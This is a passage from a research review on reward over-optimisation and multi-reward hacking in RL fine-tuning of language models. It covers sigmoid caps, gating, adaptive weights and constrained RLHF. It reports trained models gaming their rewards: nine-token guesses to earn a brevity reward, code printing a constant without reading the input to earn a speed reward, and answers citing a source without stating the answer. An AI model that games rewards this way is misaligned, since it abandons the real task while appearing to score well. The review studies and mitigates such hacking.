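In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared the raw and sigmoid rewards on four base models. Under PPO, the raw reward led to over-optimisation in three of them, and the win rate of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 fell to zero. The sigmoid reward prevented these failures. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, didn't collapse with either reward. Two of the authors judged 200 responses and put the sigmoid policies' win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the language model judge's 68.5%.

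The benefits were smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from 68% to 52% with the raw reward and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that the sigmoid helps mainly by stabilising the critic. GRPO's standardisation may also explain the smaller benefits. If half of a group scores five points above the reference and half scores six, the sigmoid reduces the gap between them from 1 to 0.004, but subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the two halves −1 and +1 with either reward.

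Even under PPO, the sigmoid did little to raise the best checkpoint's win rate. It mainly delayed the decline in win rate, so developers had more time to stop training before the model got worse.

Methods other than reshaping the final score can also delay over-optimisation. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, had a language model score each response on 13 features, such as factuality, relevance and repetitiveness, and combined the scores in a weighted sum. In a gold-model experiment like that of Gao and colleagues, the gap between proxy and gold scores was smaller than for an ordinary reward model and appeared later. The sum had no diminishing returns, but it had only 14 weights to learn, which left less room to fit chance patterns in the training data.

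### Whether a cap solves the heavy-tail problem

A cap limits how much a policy can gain from rare responses with enormous errors. In the earlier power-law example, a policy added about 15 to its average reward at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the reward can't exceed 1, the same change adds at most 0.00001. For a reward between 0 and 1, any change to the policy can raise the average reward by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is about 0.012 here. A cap therefore rules out this particular failure, as Kwa and colleagues noted.

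Making rewards level off doesn't distinguish good responses from those that score highly by luck. Suppose half of a model's responses are good and half are bad. A response's score is 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, plus an error of at least 1 that exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The designers cap the score and make the KL penalty very weak. All responses that reach the cap then earn the same reward, so the best policy is the starting model restricted to those responses.

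| Cap on the score | Share of good responses after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 77% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 100 | 51% |

With a cap of 1, every response reaches the maximum, so training has no effect. With a cap of 2, all the good responses reach the maximum, but only one in eight bad ones do. Only responses with huge errors reach a cap of 100, and such errors are almost as common among bad responses as good ones. The cap determines how selective the optimiser can be, so designers would need to know roughly where the scores stop being informative to set it well.

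A sigmoid never becomes completely flat, so a weaker penalty still makes the policy more selective, though only slowly. Making the penalty a thousand times weaker has about the same effect as raising a cap by seven points.

Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's predicted probability that a response would beat the reference with how often the judge preferred the response. The two agreed fairly well up to about 0.8 and then diverged, which suggests that scores stop being informative around that point. At 0.8, the sigmoid's slope is still 64% of its maximum, so training keeps raising scores well into the unreliable range. This pattern may explain the collapses better than heavy tails do, since the reward models Kwa and colleagues examined mostly had light tails.

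### Telling a language model that returns diminish

A task can also have rewards that level off, as when an assistant manages several objectives and further progress on each adds less and less value. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models balance their objectives in such a task. It cites earlier work by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas on soft maximin, a family of rules that give most weight to the lowest-scoring objective while still counting the others. But BioBlue leaves the balancing to the model.

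Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested diminishing returns by having Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini divide up to ten units between two objectives at each step. They told the model that each objective earns less the more it has already collected for it, and showed it its totals and rewards after every step. Since the rewards are logarithmic, the model should keep the totals roughly equal. In one version of the prompt, they added that balancing the totals is beneficial. Each condition had ten runs of 100 steps.

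They inspected the logs by hand and didn't calculate failure rates. In an accompanying post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that without the hint, both models "frequently" maximised one objective and neglected the other. With the hint, performance improved a lot and failures were "occasional". Once a model had switched to one objective, it usually didn't recover.

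In one run without the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, drifted towards the first objective, and gave it all ten units from step 11 onwards. The final totals were 1,076 and 154, so one more unit of the neglected objective was worth seven times as much as one more of the other. The model achieved about three quarters of the gain in logarithmic value that an even split would have given. In a run with the hint, GPT-4o mini moved one unit per step from the first objective to the second until the split reached 0 and 10 at step 6, and kept that split afterwards.

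In another test, the models had to keep one or two bodily levels near a target of 100, where too much is as bad as too little. Both models could usually manage one level, but with two they sometimes drove one level far past its target. In the most extreme run shown, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption by five units at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units in a step and the level was almost 11,000 above the target.

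Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that developers may have caused these failures by training models on weighted sums, which often reward an extreme choice. They point out that Anthropic's 2022 work on helpfulness and harmlessness used linear weights, but they didn't test this explanation. They also suggest that the failures may come from language models' tendency to continue patterns in their context, which fits the logs at least as well. Moving one unit per step until none is left, or adding five units each time, looks like continuing a number sequence. A model that repeated its last answer would also appear to be maximising a single objective.

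A correct description of diminishing returns, with feedback at every step, wasn't enough to keep two small models from 2024 balanced over 100 steps. Neither model received training on these rewards, so the results don't show whether training with levelled-off rewards would work. Pihlakas and Kuriakose plan a harder test with complementary goods, such as left and right shoes, where more of one is almost worthless without more of the other.

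### Objectives outside the reward

In the ten-unit budget example, an agent whose reward for x levels off but keeps rising still spends everything on x if the designers left out y. But if the reward has a hard cap at x = 6, the agent gains nothing by taking more from y once x reaches 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that every omitted objective ends at its floor doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the proxy always rises with the objectives it includes. The agent still has no reason to spend the remaining four units on y, but it may leave them unspent.

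This protection is weak when results are uncertain. Suppose each unit of budget has a 90% chance of producing a unit of x. Spending six units reaches the cap of six only 53% of the time, whereas spending all ten reaches it 99.8% of the time. An agent that doesn't value y would therefore spend the whole budget to be more certain of reaching the cap.

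## Whether adding rewards together causes failures of its own

Designers who bend or cap each reward must still choose how to combine them. *Multi-Reward Hacking* argues that this choice can ruin training even when every reward measures something people want. In one experiment, the researchers gave a language model one reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for short answers. When asked for the remainder of 46^925 divided by 21, a model trained on correctness alone answered correctly in 205 tokens, while a model trained on the sum of the two rewards answered incorrectly in eight.

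### An easy reward and a hard one

The paper's theory reduces training to a choice among three actions on a single prompt, with two yes-or-no rewards, a primary one (such as for correctness) and an auxiliary one (such as for brevity). One action earns neither reward. The auxiliary-favouring action, such as a quick guess, always earns the auxiliary reward and occasionally the primary one. The primary-favouring action, such as working through the problem, is meant to earn the primary reward but may earn nothing.

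Compatibility, η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards. In the theory, it is the same for the last two actions. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that the primary-favouring action earns the primary reward when it does not earn both. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the chances are as follows.

| Outcome | Auxiliary-favouring action | Primary-favouring action |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.10 | 0.10 |
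| Auxiliary only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Primary only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |

Under a plain sum, the auxiliary-favouring action earns 1.10 on average and the primary-favouring action earns 1.01. The gap of 0.09 equals the chance that the primary-favouring action earns nothing. But if true reward is 0.9 times the primary reward plus 0.1 times the auxiliary reward, the auxiliary-favouring action is worth 0.19 and the primary-favouring action is worth 0.83.

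Whether the sum has failed depends on what people value. In general, the auxiliary-favouring action is the wrong choice if ρ times the true weight of the primary reward exceeds the true weight of the auxiliary one. If people cared about both equally, the sum would correctly score the guess higher. So far, this is the problem Cross and colleagues describe, a trade-off proxy with the wrong exchange rate. The paper also argues that adjusting the weights doesn't reliably fix it.

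### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 applies to any symmetric aggregation rule, which gives a response the same score whichever of the two rewards it earns. The rule must also score one success higher than none, and two at least as high as one. Under such a rule, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO training drives the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action towards 1, whatever the policy's initial probabilities. The theorem is about the average update at each step and does not account for the randomness of individual groups.

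To see why, suppose the same coin toss decides whether each action earns both rewards. When they earn both, the two actions get the same score. Otherwise, the auxiliary-favouring action always gets the score for one success, while the other gets it only with probability ρ. The auxiliary-favouring action's score is therefore never lower and sometimes higher. Within a GRPO group, raising a response's reward never lowers its standardised reward, so a response that takes the auxiliary-favouring action is reinforced more on average at every stage.

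The primary-favouring action can still become more likely for a while, because a policy that already chooses it often also reinforces it often. In the paper's example, the policy starts by choosing the primary-favouring action 45% of the time, the auxiliary-favouring one 5% and the useless one 50%. True reward rises at first and then falls towards 0.19, following the usual over-optimisation curve even though neither reward contains an error.

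The takeover happens after about 10,000 updates in that example and a million in another, where η is 0.8 and ρ is 0.5. The theorem establishes where training ends up, but a run of ordinary length may be too short to get there.

The theorem sets no minimum on what a second success adds, so it covers rules with diminishing returns across rewards. The table compares some of these rules with two that the theorem doesn't cover, again with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9.

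| Rule | Score for one success | Score for both | Auxiliary-favouring action | Primary-favouring action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| ln(1 + sum) | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gating | 0.5 for primary, 0 for auxiliary | 1 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

Neither diminishing nor increasing returns would change the ranking, because the two actions are equally likely to earn both rewards, so the value of a second success cancels out. Applying a nonlinear function to each yes-or-no reward separately has even less effect. Such a reward has only two values, and GRPO's standardisation removes any change in the distance between them, which is why the log-sigmoid AND behaved like the plain sum in the paper's experiments.

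That cancellation depends on a strong assumption. The theory has no action that represents becoming both correct and brief more often, though a model may learn to do this in practice.

### Nine-token answers

The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, two small open models, for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems. Answers could be up to 512 tokens long, and any answer under 200 tokens earned the brevity reward. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of held-out problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

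| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Share of answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Each reward standardised separately | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

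Every way of combining the rewards except gating produced answers of nine tokens, just long enough to guess a number in the required format. These guesses still did better than the untrained model, probably because its answers averaged nearly 512 tokens and many would have reached the length limit before finishing. The plain sum also produced more answers that were both correct and short than rewarding correctness alone did, so it was an improvement by that measure, though gating did better still.

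A second, deliberately flawed auxiliary reward favoured any negative final answer, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5% of problems. With the plain sum, all of Qwen3-4B's answers became negative and pass@4 fell to 0.041. Gating kept pass@4 at 0.632.

The same pattern appeared in programming, where the primary reward required a program to pass all its tests. One auxiliary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs could do, and another to programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which none could. For Qwen3-4B, the plain sum lowered pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350 with the 60-millisecond reward and to 0.108 with the 3-millisecond reward. In the sample outputs, a model trained this way printed a constant without reading the input. Under gating, pass@4 was 0.595 and 0.585 respectively, and in one case the model made its program faster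 by replacing a slow nested loop with running totals.

On a model with 30 billion parameters, the plain sum with the negative-answer reward matched correctness-only training for most of the run, then collapsed to 4% accuracy, so a shorter trial would have looked safe. A developer who watched only accuracy might also have missed the problem in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. That model started at 6% accuracy, and the collapsed version ended at 17%, compared with 20% for training on correctness alone.

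Neither of the two KL penalty weights tested both prevented collapse and let the model learn much. With a weight of 0.01, the plain sum still collapsed. With a weight of 1, Qwen3-4B kept its ordinary behaviour but hardly learned anything, and its accuracy in the brevity experiment rose only from 4.9% to 5.4%.

### Why a small weight doesn't reliably help

Weighting correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, to reflect that correctness matters much more, still failed at both model sizes. With the negative-answer reward in place of brevity, the same weights failed on Qwen3-1.7B but not on Qwen3-4B, where pass@4 was 0.616.

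The main reason is that GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which discards the size of the gap between them. If a group of eight contains one short answer and no correct ones, the short answer receives an advantage of 2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001. But if one of the other seven is correct, and correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the correct answer receives 2.63 and the short answer −0.08. The weights therefore matter only in groups that contain a correct answer.

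A model that solves a problem 5% of the time produces no correct answer in 66% of groups of eight answers, compared with 0.4% of groups for a model that solves it half the time. This may also help explain the difference between the two Qwen models. Both began below 7% accuracy, but with correctness as the only reward, the larger one reached 50% and the smaller one 31%, so the larger model probably started producing groups with correct answers sooner.

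The researchers also calculated safe weights for their theoretical model with η = 0. When ρ is 0.9, GRPO chooses the primary-favouring action as long as the auxiliary weight is below the primary one. When ρ is 0.5 and the policy initially prefers the auxiliary-favouring action, the auxiliary weight must be below 29% of the primary weight. When ρ is 0.3 and the policy has the same initial preference, even an auxiliary weight one-thousandth of the primary weight is too large.

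Without the division by the spread, any ratio below ρ is safe. The experiments included Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without this division, but only with equal weights, which should fail according to the theory. It did fail, but the experiments didn't test whether a small weight would have worked. Even if it did, a weight low enough for one prompt might still be too high for a harder one.

### Why the minimum rule also fails

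When the combined reward is the lower of the two, a short wrong answer earns nothing, but neither does a long correct one. In the theoretical model, solving the problem and guessing tie at 0.10, so there is no incentive to solve rather than guess. In the brevity experiment, less than 1% of the untrained model's answers were both correct and short. A lucky guess earned the full reward, while careful working that passed 200 tokens earned none, and both Qwen models ended up guessing.

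With the negative-answer reward, taking the minimum of the rewards could give a positive reward only on the about 5% of problems whose answers were negative. Qwen3-1.7B mostly avoided the shortcut but learned less, reaching a pass@4 of 0.387, compared with 0.481 when trained on correctness alone. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 fell to 0.051.

The strict AND rule did better on two Llama models with an easier set of problems and a 128-token limit for the brevity reward. The models started at about 50% accuracy and learned to fit real working into the limit, which kept accuracy between 55% and 62%. A strict AND can therefore work when the policy already satisfies both conditions legitimately fairly often.

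### Gating the auxiliary reward

The paper's remedy is to give the auxiliary reward only when a response also gets the primary reward, called the anchor. With two rewards, the formula is P × (1 + λA)/(1 + λ), where P is the primary reward, A is the auxiliary reward, and λ sets how much the auxiliary reward counts. The researchers used λ = 1, so a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer scores 0.5, and a short correct answer scores 1.

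With this rule, GRPO drives the probability of the primary-favouring action towards 1 in the same theoretical model (Theorem 2). This holds for any positive λ, provided ρ is above zero and η is below 1. Intuitively, an answer that earns only the auxiliary reward ties for the lowest score in its group, so its advantage can never be positive.

Gating also worked with three rewards. When the researchers added the rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers together, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to 1.8%. With gating it was 45.2%, compared with 50.3% using the correctness reward alone, and the model gave no more negative answers than it would have otherwise.

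However, the bonus can still make a less accurate policy score higher. If long answers are correct 90% of the time and short ones 60% of the time, the long answers earn 0.45 on average and the short ones 0.60. Theorem 2 doesn't cover this case because its two actions are equally likely to be both correct and short. The Llama models may have faced a similar trade-off in the brevity experiment, where their accuracy was 76.6% with correctness alone but only 65.7% and 62.7% with gating. In the example, lowering λ to 0.25 would make the long answers score higher, at 0.72. In the Qwen3-1.7B experiments, though, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% for values of λ from 0.25 to 4, with no clear trend.

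Designers who don't know which reward should be the anchor need a way to choose one. The researchers suggest training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps, measuring how far each copy has moved from the original in KL divergence per token, and choosing the reward that caused the smallest move. The idea is that a shortcut, such as always giving the same bare guess, is very rare in the original model, so a copy that adopts it moves far. In tests on the Qwen models, the copies trained on auxiliary rewards moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so correctness came out as the anchor every time.

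Computing the divergence on the trained copy's responses exposes a new habit, but the other direction, computed on the original model's responses, can miss it because the original model almost never produces such responses. If the copy takes a shortcut in 5% of its responses and otherwise behaves as before, the divergence computed on the original model's responses can't exceed 0.051, however strange the shortcut is.

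The researchers acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee agreement with people's true goals. If a model already gave short answers almost every time, training it for brevity would hardly change it, and the method could select brevity over correctness. The method also assumes that at least one reward has no rare shortcut, and it requires an extra training run for each reward. Gating assumes that one objective has priority. The paper doesn't resolve what to do when several objectives have priority or none does, and its theorems cover only two yes-or-no rewards.

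### Standardising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, instead locate the fault in how GRPO standardises the total reward. If a group has two responses and one earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both. Their method standardises each reward within the group before adding the results, so earning both rewards gives twice the advantage of earning one. It then standardises the totals across the whole batch, which keeps the updates from growing as designers add rewards. Training occasionally failed without this last step.

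They report that the method beat GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy was up to 6.3% higher for one model and 2.3% higher for another, and more of the answers stayed short. In the mathematics task, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under their method. Leaving out the division by the spread gave no overall improvement, and in the tool-use task the model then failed to learn the required format.

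Standardising each reward separately gives a rare success more credit, but it still gives the rewards equal weight. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, six are short and wrong, one is long and correct, and one receives no reward. The table shows the advantages before any standardisation across the batch.

| Method | Each short wrong answer | The long correct answer | All six short wrong answers together |
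|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise the sum | 0.38 | 0.38 | 2.27 |
| Standardise each reward | 0.20 | 0.91 | 1.20 |

The correct answer now receives over four times as much as each guess, but the six guesses together still receive more, so guessing becomes more common relative to careful work. *Multi-Reward Hacking* also tested MO-GRPO, which standardises each reward separately in the same way but omits the final batch step. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to MO-GRPO, and in the theoretical model it can keep choosing the action that favours the primary reward if the rewards are compatible enough, which means η above 0.18 when ρ = 0.9 and groups have eight members. But in the experiments on Qwen models, it did about as badly as the plain sum on mathematics and only slightly better on programming.

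These results don't directly contradict those of Liu and colleagues, whose tasks used different rewards. Liu and colleagues also found that weights can fail when one reward is much easier than another, because the model may keep optimising for the easier one. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold, a form of gating that earlier work had used. They report that this protected the high-priority objective better than increasing its weight did. With gating in place, the weights also had more of their intended effect.

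### Weights that change during training

Gating requires designers to rank the rewards. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, instead change the weights during training. They describe the failure in two stages. First, a sum with fixed weights gives the same score to different combinations of successes, so a correct but badly formatted answer may earn as much as a well-formatted wrong one. Then the policy learns the easy rewards and succeeds so rarely on the hard one that training can no longer reinforce those successes.

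An experiment in *Multi-Reward Hacking* supports the second stage. One method reduced the weight on brevity to zero within about twenty steps once more than half the answers were short. Training then continued on correctness alone, but this didn't undo the collapse the brevity reward had caused, and the model kept giving nine-token guesses until the end.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. Any answer up to 2,800 tokens received the full length reward, so very short answers scored no higher on length, yet the model's answers still became much shorter.

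Their remedy weights each reward in proportion to a priority, which is the product of three factors. The first grows as the reward's average falls below the mean of all the averages. The second grows with how much the reward varies relative to its average, and the third grows if the reward has stopped improving or is getting worse.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.2, every answer earns full marks for format and length, and none of the averages is changing. With their settings, the weights become 2.84 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the others. A well-formatted wrong answer of acceptable length earns 0.16, whereas a correct answer that fails on format and length earns 2.84. With equal weights, the wrong answer would earn 2 and the correct one 1.

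The table shows average scores out of 100 on three mathematics tests. In the fifth row, accuracy has a weight of 1.5 and the others 0.75 each.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights, GRPO | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Equal weights, GDPO | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Equal weights, PPO | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| Double weight on accuracy, GRPO | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
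| Changing weights, GRPO | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

GRPO with equal weights lost 18 points of accuracy, while GDPO lost 3 and PPO, which doesn't compare responses within a group, lost less than 2. The algorithm therefore seems to cause much of the loss, although PPO also learned less about format and may simply have optimised less. Doubling the weight on correctness was a weak test of reweighting, because a wrong answer that met both easy conditions still earned 1.5 (0.75 + 0.75), the same as a correct answer that met neither.

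Changing the weights raised accuracy above its initial level but worsened the format and length scores. The average of the three scores was 66.8, compared with 75.4 for equal weights, so the method is better only if accuracy matters most. It gives more weight to whichever reward is lagging, even one that is hard to earn and of little value, because it doesn't account for importance unless the designers add it. The main results come from single runs, and two of the alternative settings that Yuan and colleagues tried ended with lower accuracy than the untrained model.

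On a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, equal weights raised accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9, while weights that changed during training raised it to 18.6. A fixed sum can therefore improve a model, but by less than changing weights would.

### A search agent with five rewards

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a less controlled case with rewards closer to those of a real product. A 4-billion-parameter model answered questions using a search tool. Its main reward was the overlap between its answer and the correct one, scored from 0 to 1. It also earned points for using words from the passages it retrieved and lost points for excessive searches, repeated queries and badly formed tool calls.

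When Verma added these five parts together, the training score rose to about 0.50 by step 1,000, but the share of held-out questions answered exactly fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training broke down around step 1,302. Doubling the maximum response length didn't prevent a second breakdown at step 1,416, so Verma attributed the problem to adding the rewards together rather than to the length limit.

The new reward was f + f × σ(f) × b, where f is the overlap score, σ is the sigmoid function and b is the sum of the other four parts. The multiplier on b is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an overlap of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma argues that a smooth gate works better than an abrupt one because it keeps the reward differentiable and gives a nearly correct answer some credit for good behaviour. The second reason is sound, but the reward doesn't need to be differentiable, since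 GRPO never differentiates it. The gate also removes the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so needless searches don't lower the reward for that answer.

With answer overlap as the only reward, the agent made too many searches and collapsed, so Verma stopped the run at about step 600. A run with the ungated sum did not collapse, though it did worse than the gated version. The extra rewards therefore seem to have helped here even without a gate. Verma suggests that several different rewards are less likely to all stop providing a learning signal at once. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, training on correctness alone was stable and gave the highest or nearly the highest accuracy.

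The measurements are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the agent's best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference. That gap is slightly larger than the fall attributed to the linear sum. Verma also tried GDPO and classes it as a failed idea.

A gate can't help a model that gets nearly every answer wrong, because it then blocks nearly all the extra rewards. Verma recommends first training such a model on worked examples, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

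### From yes-or-no rewards to graded ones

The strongest evidence for this kind of failure comes from artificial yes-or-no rewards that the researchers chose because they were easy to exploit. Many real rewards are also yes-or-no, including unit tests, format checks and individual rubric criteria. Part of the mechanism is weaker with graded rewards.

A graded primary reward can still separate wrong answers from one another, so its larger weight still has an effect. Suppose no answer in a group is fully correct, but the long ones earn partial credit of 0.4 and the short ones 0.2. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the long answers get 0.36 and the short ones 0.28. With a yes-or-no correctness reward, they would get 0 and 0.1, so the short answers would score higher. Partial credit has to reflect real progress, and the gap between answers has to be large enough to outweigh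 the brevity reward. If the long answers earned partial credit of only 0.3, their total would be 0.27, below the short answers' 0.28.

Yuan and colleagues tested graded rewards by training models to answer questions with citations. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, weighting the rewards equally raised Llama-3.1-8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. In one example, a model cited the passage that contained the answer, "Rob Davies", but never gave the name. On ASQA, the other set of questions, equal weights improved both scores. Changing the weights raised ELI5 correctness to 65.3, three times its initial level. This large gain came from a single run and was measured by an automatic evaluator, so it needs replication.

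One test, in which a learned reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence separately, showed almost no harm from adding the rewards together. Equal weights raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 57.9 to 78.9, and changing the weights added only another 0.6. The three scores tended to rise together, so the policy had little opportunity to raise one by lowering another. However, the same reward model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so the test couldn't have detected a policy that exploited the reward model's errors.

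Wang and colleagues found that learned scores for helpfulness and harmlessness can still interfere with each other. Grading the rewards therefore doesn't remove the danger if a policy can easily raise one score at the expense of another.

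## Whether anyone can predict where the gains run out

Weights, caps and gates all depend on how much one more unit of an objective is worth, given how much there already is. Armstrong wanted to build this information into the agent's learning process, but Flo doubted that anyone could supply it. Flo argued that the exact shape of diminishing returns is hard to infer, and that assuming the wrong rate causes slightly milder versions of the failures caused by ignoring diminishing returns. An agent could average over several possible curves, but Flo suspected that the slowest-diminishing ones would dominate the average.

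### How much depends on the curve

Suppose the robot between the two squares is 99% confident in the left-square reward. If we ignore travel and discounting, it should take its first turn on the right once the next turn on the left would earn only 1/99 as much. The table shows how long that takes under different curves.

| Reward for the next turn after n turns on a square | Turns on the left before the first on the right |
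|---|---|
| 1/n | 99 |
| 1/√n | 9,801 |
| 1/(ln n + 1) | about 4 × 10^42 |
| Equal average of 1/n and 1/(ln n + 1) | about 10^21 |

A robot with the third curve would stay on the left for about 10^26 years, even at a billion turns a second. That curve comes from Armstrong's example, where a robot with 90% confidence moved away after 2,981 turns.

Suppose that rewards fall as 1/n but the robot assumes 1/√n. After 9,801 turns it still has not visited the right square. With the correct curve it would have spent 98 of those turns there. This would have lowered its total reward by about 0.01 if the left-square reward is the true one, and raised it by 5.2 if the right-square reward is. The mistaken robot does eventually visit the right square, unlike a robot that assumes constant returns, so its failure is milder, as Flo expected.

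The last row of the table supports Flo's suspicion about averages. After many turns on the left, 1/n is almost zero, so nearly all of the average comes from the slower curve. Even a 10% weight on that curve raises the switching point from 99 turns to about 8,200.

Averaging means the agent doesn't have to choose a single curve, but this result depends on how it scales the curves. Over a million turns on one square, the 1/n curve adds up to about 14 and the slower one to about 73,000. If the agent divides each curve by its total before averaging, it again switches after 99 turns, because the fastest-diminishing curve now dominates.

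The early part of a curve may not be enough to identify it either. For n from 1 to 20, 1/√n and 1/(ln n + 1) differ by at most 0.12, and from 10 to 20 by at most 0.03. Yet their switching points differ by a factor of more than 10^38. Extrapolation sometimes works. Gao and colleagues predicted gold scores far beyond the range they had fitted, but they had a gold model to supply the scores for the fit.

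### Finding where each reward stops helping

Designers may need to know only where the marginal gain reaches zero, not the whole curve, to avoid over-optimisation. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this the proxy point, the value of a proxy reward beyond which true performance declines. They try to find the proxy point of each reward, then train a model to reach those values without exceeding them.

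They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely the model's line matches the wording of the real one, including synonyms and phrasing. The other is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same intent, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers used the average of six measures instead of human ratings. Three measured overlap with the real line, and three measured the variety and length of the output. They chose this evaluation score because training on either reward eventually lowered it, not because it resembled human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether designers can find proxy points when they exist, but not how common such points are.

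When the researchers trained on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at different reward values from the proxy points, where the score had peaked for each reward separately. They attribute this difference to correlation between the rewards.

Correlation between rewards can move a proxy point. Suppose that two rewards both favour longer replies, and that true performance peaks when they add up to 10. If the first reward rises while the second stays at zero, the first has a proxy point of 10. If the two always rise together, each has a proxy point of 5. Someone who measured each reward alone would set both limits at 10, and training could then push the total to 20, far past the peak.

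The evidence for this effect is limited, because Moskovitz and colleagues studied a single pair of rewards and didn't vary the correlation between them. The highest point is a prediction from the fitted surface, and no single run reached it. The surface kept much the same shape, though, when they reduced the number of evaluations in each run from 20 to five.

### Training that stops at the proxy point

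The most successful methods in the experiment reverse the usual roles of the reward and the KL penalty. The policy is trained mainly to stay close to the original model, provided that METEOR and the intent score reach their thresholds of 0.23 and 0.48. Each reward has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that changes during training. The weight grows in proportion to the shortfall while the reward is below its threshold, and shrinks once the reward is above it.

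In one version, the weights stay between 0 and 1, so a reward that has passed its threshold gradually stops mattering. It may still keep rising as a side effect of training on the other reward, as the intent score did. In the other version, the weights can fall to −1, so a reward that is too high counts against the policy. This version gave slightly better final results. In both versions, the policy's returns diminish abruptly at the estimated proxy point.

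Both also achieved higher evaluation scores than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had picked the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. A third method, which maximised the weighted sum but constrained each reward not to exceed its threshold, did less well. Its objective pushed the rewards up while its constraints pushed them down, and the weights oscillated.

Errors of 10% in the thresholds affected the results. When the thresholds were too low, performance improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value, and when they were too high, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. For METEOR, 10% is only about 0.02, so designers would have to locate the proxy point quite precisely. Thresholds from single-reward runs also did worse than those from the fitted surface.

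Locating the proxy points took ten training runs. To save computation, the researchers also searched for them within a single run, using the Nelder–Mead method. With two rewards, the method starts with three pairs of thresholds, trains the policy to reach each pair in turn, and evaluates the result. It then replaces the worst pair with one on the opposite side of the other two and repeats the process, taking larger or smaller steps depending on the scores.

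The search gave strong results in 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. It sometimes settled on a local peak instead of the highest one. The range of achievable thresholds was also small, so the first three pairs could easily have included a good pair.

When the researchers added a third reward, BLEU (another measure of overlap with the real line), the search again beat tuned fixed weights, using about a third as many training steps. This test was less independent, because BLEU was also one of the six measures in the evaluation score.

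The main limitation is that every version needs access to the true objective or something close to it. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest pausing training periodically to consult human evaluators or another AI system. Proxy points from one model may also be wrong for another, just as the weights in *Multi-Reward Hacking* were safe at one model size and unsafe at another.

### What later work adds

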